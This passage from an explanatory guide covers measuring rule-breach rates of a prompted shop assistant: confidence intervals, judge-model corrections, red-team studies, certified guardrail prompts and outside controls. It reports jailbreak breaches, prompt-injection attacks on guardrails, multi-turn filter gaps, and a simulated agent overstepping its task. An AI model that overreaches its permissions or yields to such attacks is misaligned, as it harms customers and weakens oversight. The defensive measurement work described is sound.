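The textbook alternative, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable when failures are rare. If there are no failures, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, however few runs there were. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) showed in simulations that, in small evaluations, such intervals contain the true value far less often than they should, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Some recent agent benchmarks already do this. *AgentCIScope* (2026), for example, reports a Wilson interval for every data leakage rate across its 936 tasks.

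Direct testing becomes impractical for very low failure rates, since showing that a rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs without a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from smaller tests instead. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behavior, then use the highest estimates to predict what will happen with far more queries. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. A small team is unlikely to do this, but a provider with millions of users could.

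### Scoring the forecasts

Now the team can compare its forecasts with the 12 failures in 200. Suppose one developer predicted 1% and another 6%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. Lower is better:

$$0.06\,(1-q)^2 + 0.94\,q^2$$

This gives 0.0589 for the forecast of 1% and 0.0564 for the forecast of 6%. The scores barely differ, even though one developer was wrong by a factor of six, because the Brier score equals $\hat p(1-\hat p) + (q-\hat p)^2$. The first term, 0.0564, is the same for every forecast. The second is the squared error, which is only $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ for the forecast of 1%.

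The logarithmic score is more sensitive to errors about rare events:

$$-0.06\ln q - 0.94\ln(1-q)$$

The logarithmic score is 0.286 for the 1% forecast and 0.227 for the 6% forecast. Over 200 independent conversations, this difference makes the data about 130,000 times as likely under the 6% forecast as under the 1% forecast. The score also has no upper limit on the penalty for false certainty. If a developer said the assistant would *never* promise a refund, that was a forecast of 0%, and one breach makes the score infinite. Some teams may find this too harsh and set a minimum forecast, such as 0.01%.

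Either score allows a fair comparison between people only when they are scored on the same data. A score of 0.227 can't be called good or bad on its own, because even a perfect forecaster scores worse on a rule that fails more often.

### From test results to real traffic

To predict how the assistant will do overall, the team multiplies each rate by the expected share of such conversations and adds up the products. The following results and shares are invented:

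| Kind of conversation | Breaches | Rate and 95% interval | Share of traffic | Contribution to overall rate | Contribution at upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 of 300 | 0% (0–1.3%) | 95% | 0% | 1.20% |
| Long | 12 of 200 | 6% (3.5–10.2%) | 3% | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Role-laden | 4 of 100 | 4% (1.6–9.8%) | 1.5% | 0.06% | 0.15% |
| Hostile | 5 of 20 | 25% (11–47%) | 0.5% | 0.13% | 0.23% |

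The best estimate is about 0.37%, or 37 breaches in 10,000 conversations. (The upper limit for short conversations is 1.3%, not 1%, because the Wilson interval divides its 5% chance of error between both ends.)

All the observed breaches came from the other three kinds of conversation, but short conversations contribute by far the most uncertainty because there are so many of them. The next test should cover more short conversations, which are also the easiest to collect. If the shop read 3,000 of them from its logs and found no breach, the largest plausible contribution from short conversations would fall from 1.2% to about 0.12%.

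A team that samples its logs can take more of its sample from where it expects problems. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this every day. Its system picks popular and suspicious items more often, then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the result still reflects what users saw. The shop could read every long conversation and one in 20 short ones, and count each short one 20 times. Dobi and colleagues also found that the measured rates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to rely on complaints.

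The team should repeat the tests whenever it changes the prompt or the provider changes the model. Small improvements are hard to confirm. If breaches in long conversations fall from 12 in 200 to 5 in 200 with a new prompt, a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the two prompts were equally good. Running the same scripts on both versions helps, because the difficulty of the scripts can't explain the difference.

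If a team tests 20 versions of a prompt on the same conversations and keeps one that had no failures, it may have picked a version that was merely lucky. To support a claim that the chosen version fails at most 1% of the time, the team needs about 600 clean runs instead of 300. Alternatively, it can set aside 300 fresh conversations and use them to test only the final version.

### When a judge model does the reading

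Reading hundreds of conversations is tedious, and many teams give the job to a judge model. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of real breaches that the judge flags, and $w$ the share of compliant conversations that it flags wrongly. The judge then reports a rate of

$$m = s\theta + w(1-\theta)$$

When breaches are rare, nearly all conversations are compliant, so the false alarms in the second term can far exceed the first term. The judge in *SEQUOR* wrongly failed 11.5% of compliant answers, which was tolerable there because models broke rules in a large share of replies. If the shop used that judge on a rule that fails in 1% of conversations, the measured failure rate would be 12.4%. Even a far more accurate judge can have this problem. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of items break a policy and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so about half of all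 flags are false.

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction:

$$\theta = \frac{m-w}{s-w}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which comes from medical screening, with $s$ and $w$ estimated from answers that people have labeled. Suppose the shop's judge catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 2% of compliant conversations. If it flags 2.93% of all conversations, the corrected breach rate is $(0.0293-0.02)/(0.95-0.02) = 1.0\%$.

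The corrected failure rate is less exact than it looks, because it depends on $w$, which the team has only estimated. If people labeled 400 compliant replies and the judge wrongly flagged eight, the Wilson interval for $w$ runs from 1.0% to 3.9%. The corrected failure rate could then be anything from zero to about 2%, even before counting the other sources of error. Lee and colleagues provide an interval that accounts for all of these sources, and suggest labeling more of whichever kind of reply adds the most uncertainty, which for a rare breach is compliant replies.

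A related method tests whether a failure rate is below a ceiling $\alpha$. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the ceiling into the rate that the judge would report, $a = w + (s-w)\alpha$, and subtract a margin for uncertainty. With $n$ judged conversations, $n_1$ labeled breaches and $n_0$ labeled compliant replies, the reported rate has to fall below

$$a - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{\alpha^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 w(1-w)}{n_0}}$$

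for 95% confidence. Take the same judge, a ceiling of 1%, 10,000 judged conversations, 100 labeled breaches and 400 labeled compliant replies. The threshold comes to about 1.8%. But the judge flags 2% of conversations even when the assistant never breaks the rule, so a perfect assistant would usually fail. The shop would need more than 660 labeled compliant replies to give it even odds of passing. It could support the same claim with 300 clean conversations that a person reads directly. Feng and colleagues' method can save a lot of labor for ceilings such as 25%, which they use in their main illustration, but it does much less for the rates that matter to a shop.

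It takes less work to have the judge flag possible breaches and people review only those. In 2,000 conversations, the judge described above would flag about 59, which a person could read in an afternoon. The review removes the false alarms, so the only remaining errors are breaches the judge missed. The team can estimate how many it missed by planting known breaches among the conversations and counting how many the judge catches, though invented breaches may be easier to spot than real ones. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, similarly starts with violations that software can verify and uses a judge only for the rest. It uses the corrected rate as a check on the main result.

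A team can't safely assume that its judge is too strict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judgments about human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant answers. For one judge in one setting, the ratio was about 20 to one.

A judge's errors can also change with the model it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as $J = s - w$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Because the correction divides by $J$, a small mistake in a weak judge's estimated error rates becomes a large mistake in the result. In one of Fiedler's examples, using the same error rates for both models led to the confident but false conclusion that the better model was worse. A team that switches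 models should therefore label some of the new model's answers before it trusts the old correction.

Agreement between judges is a poor substitute for this check when breaches are rare. Two judges who each flag 1% of conversations at random agree 98% of the time. Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents reported no such statistic, though the papers were not a random sample. It proposes an alpha of at least 0.80 when a score decides whether a system goes live. A team can follow this advice with little extra work.

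### Simulated users and artificial questions

Simulated customers cost less than real ones, but they behave differently. Caban cites a study in which the choice of simulator changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated users also asked more questions than real people and were more polite. Their politeness is a drawback when the shop wants to know how its assistant treats an angry customer.

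Simulated attackers have a worse problem, since they can stop attacking. For *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B to attack other models. In early runs of 30 turns, it stopped attacking after about 15 and began thanking its target for "thoughtful insights". A team that read only the final score would wrongly conclude that the target had withstood 30 turns of attack.

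Owiredu-Ashley then limited conversations to ten rounds and told the attacker not to copy the target's tone. The attacker pursued five harmful goals against each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and the same three models served as judges. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a breach, three of them in the first round. In the others, the targets tended to refuse more firmly as the conversation went on. This is some evidence against the idea that persistence always weakens a model's refusals, but a weak attacker could produce the same pattern. The attacker also refused to attack three times, always against Gemini, which made Gemini look safer than it was. Owiredu-Ashley counts these as three of ten possible turns, but five ten-round conversations allow up to 50, so the effect was probably small.

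The judges agreed on all four breaches and disagreed mainly about whether a refusal was firm or soft. That is reassuring for a shop that only needs to know whether the model made a promise. It is less reassuring for a rule with an unclear boundary, where replies like "I'm sure we can sort this out" are the ones in dispute. With only one conversation for each pair of model and goal, the overall breach rate of 27% has a Wilson interval from 11% to 52%, and Owiredu-Ashley makes no claims about how the three models rank.

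The format of a test question can matter even more than the choice of attacker. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios in which an agent had to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. For 48 of the scenarios, the models answered the same question in five equivalent formats, such as a menu, the same menu reordered and an open question. Across these formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act changed by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

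Every model also asked the user less often when it carried out the task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% when judging to 4.2% when using tools. The two settings differed in several ways, so the reason is unclear. Still, to find out whether its assistant would promise a refund in a given situation, the shop has to put it in that situation with the real prompt and tools, because asking it won't reveal much.

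In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally tested three models on when to act and when to ask. When an explicit written rule determined the right decision, the models got 97.3 to 100% of cases right, averaged over the two kinds of case. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The cases were short and nobody was trying to cause a failure, so the results are weak evidence of how models behave forty messages into an argument. They do suggest that a team with a vague rule should make it explicit before concluding that prompts don't work.

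Pochampally's method of matched pairs, which compares two scenarios that are identical except for one feature, such as whether the user can undo the action, is worth copying. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched human labels more often than any other model, yet it was equally willing to act in both scenarios in all 12 pairs that varied the stakes. The shop could run each refund conversation twice, once with the sentence "your manager already approved this" and once without. If refund promises appear only in the first version, the team knows to fix how the model responds to that claim.

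### A certificate for a prompted judge

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) describes a way to certify the failure rate of a prompt-based guardrail, here a judge model that screens messages or replies. The user sets a ceiling on the share of attacks that the judge may miss. Software then writes many candidate prompts, tests them on labeled attacks not used in writing them, and calculates an upper bound on each prompt's miss rate, adjusted for the number of candidates. Among the prompts whose bound is below the ceiling, it picks the one that wrongly blocks the fewest harmless messages. If no prompt qualifies, the basic version of the method returns nothing, as happened in four of 12 prompt-injection settings. A second version, which rewrites prompts in response to the results, found a qualifying prompt in all 12.

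In every setting with a certified prompt, the miss rate on fresh data stayed below the ceiling, but the prompts also blocked some harmless messages. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and attacks hidden in outside content, a 10% ceiling produced a prompt that let through 78% of harmless inputs, while a 30% ceiling produced one that let through 89%. Even a 10% miss rate is high for a rule that protects customers' addresses.

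The certificate applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the test data. Jawad and colleagues write that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate it, and that it does not cover attackers who adapt. They also tested attackers with up to 100 attempts. With prompts from two ordinary optimizers, the judge eventually missed 80% of these attacks, while with a prompt certified at 10% it missed no more than 7%. However, the judge with the certified prompt had blocked 42% of harmless inputs in the main test. Jawad and colleagues recommend using certified prompts as one layer of protection among several.

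### Which rules may rest on a prompt

A measured failure rate is useful because it can settle where a rule belongs. Let $N$ be the number of conversations per week, $\theta$ the failure rate, $H$ the average harm of a breach in money, $e$ the share of breaches that an outside control would prevent, and $K$ the control's weekly cost, including the harmless replies it holds up. The control is worth having if

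$$N\theta eH > K$$

Suppose a forbidden refund promise costs the shop $40 on average, and a separate check on replies would stop 80% of these promises for $200 a week. With 10,000 conversations a week, the check pays for itself if the failure rate is above $200/(10{,}000 \times 0.8 \times 40) \approx 0.06\%$. The table's estimate was 0.37%, so the shop should add the check.

This calculation works for small, frequent losses that the shop can put right, but it works badly for harm that nobody can undo. If the assistant gives a customer's new address to her violent former partner, a low average does not help her. For rules meant to prevent such harm, the team should use the upper limit of the interval instead of the best estimate, and ask whether it could accept even one breach.

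| Rule | Harm of one breach | Can the shop undo it? | Where the rule should rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep replies under 120 words | Slight annoyance | No need | Prompt |
| Never promise a refund | About $40, or a dispute | Usually | Prompt plus a check on replies; an employee approves every payout |
| Cancel an order only if the customer confirms | A lost or late order | Until it ships | A confirmation button in the software |
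| Never reveal another customer's data | Possibly severe | No | A lookup tied to the login session |
| Never explain how to repair a kettle's wiring | Possibly death | No | A fixed reply and a handover to a person |

The last rule is the hardest, because the harm is irreversible and ordinary code can't recognize every piece of repair advice. But code can reply to any message that mentions wiring or sparks with a fixed safety notice and forward the message to a human colleague, so the prompt has to handle only the messages the code misses. If that leaves too much risk, the shop can decide that its assistant won't discuss faulty appliances at all.

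#### Outside controls fail too

Human approval is a common control outside the prompt, but people approve things they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that tried to exceed its task seven times in a day. Those who wrote standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, such as spending money, blocked less overreach than those who decided on each action separately. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they approved 133 of the 148 oversteps that went through.

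The other 15 ran under "allow" rules, so none got past a "never" rule. This is partly because Yan had assigned each action to a category by hand, whereas a real system might miscategorize some. But it suggests that the control failed mainly where it left the decision to a person.

Filters have gaps as well. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) point out in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* that a filter checking one message at a time can approve every step of a conversation that is harmful as a whole. When they tested existing filters on entire conversations, Meta's Llama Guard 3 separated harmful from harmless ones almost perfectly if a model had written them. Given a random pair of human-written conversations, one harmful and one harmless, it ranked the harmful one higher only about 70% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Another filter, Qwen3Guard, did almost as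 well on human-written conversations as on model-written ones. The output filter that leaked nothing in Deep and colleagues' attacks could not have recognized a secret in altered form.

So the team should measure every control's failure rate in the same way. But the objection doesn't make all controls equivalent to prompts. If the order lookup takes the customer number from the login session, its correctness doesn't depend on what the customer writes. A bug in that code can expose a lot of data, but a programmer can find it with ordinary tests, and once it is fixed, a cleverer message won't bring it back. Teams have no such assurance with judge models, classifiers or tired employees, so they should not count them as equivalent to a permission in code.

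#### Testing on a small budget

The money and time that testing requires are a serious objection. Owiredu-Ashley, working without institutional funding, planned 6,000 conversations but ran 15. At two minutes each, a person needs ten hours to read 300 conversations, and the shop has several rules to test across four kinds of conversation.

A team can skip much of this work by measuring only the failure rates that could change its decision. The shop doesn't need to know how often its assistant would reveal an address if the software never gives it one. It doesn't need a precise rate for reply length either, because reply length matters little. That leaves the refund rule and the repair rule. For refunds, showing that the failure rate is below the break-even point of 0.06% would take about 4,800 conversations without a failure, or 160 hours of reading. Unless the shop already has those results,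 installing the $200 check is cheaper.

A small team can also make a weaker claim. About 60 runs without a failure support a failure rate of at most 5%, and two people can read that many in an hour. Five friends competing for a small prize, with 30 messages each, will find the most obvious ways to get a refund promise. If nobody has time for this, the team can still record its forecasts, mark the rule as unmeasured, and require an employee to approve every payout until someone runs the test.
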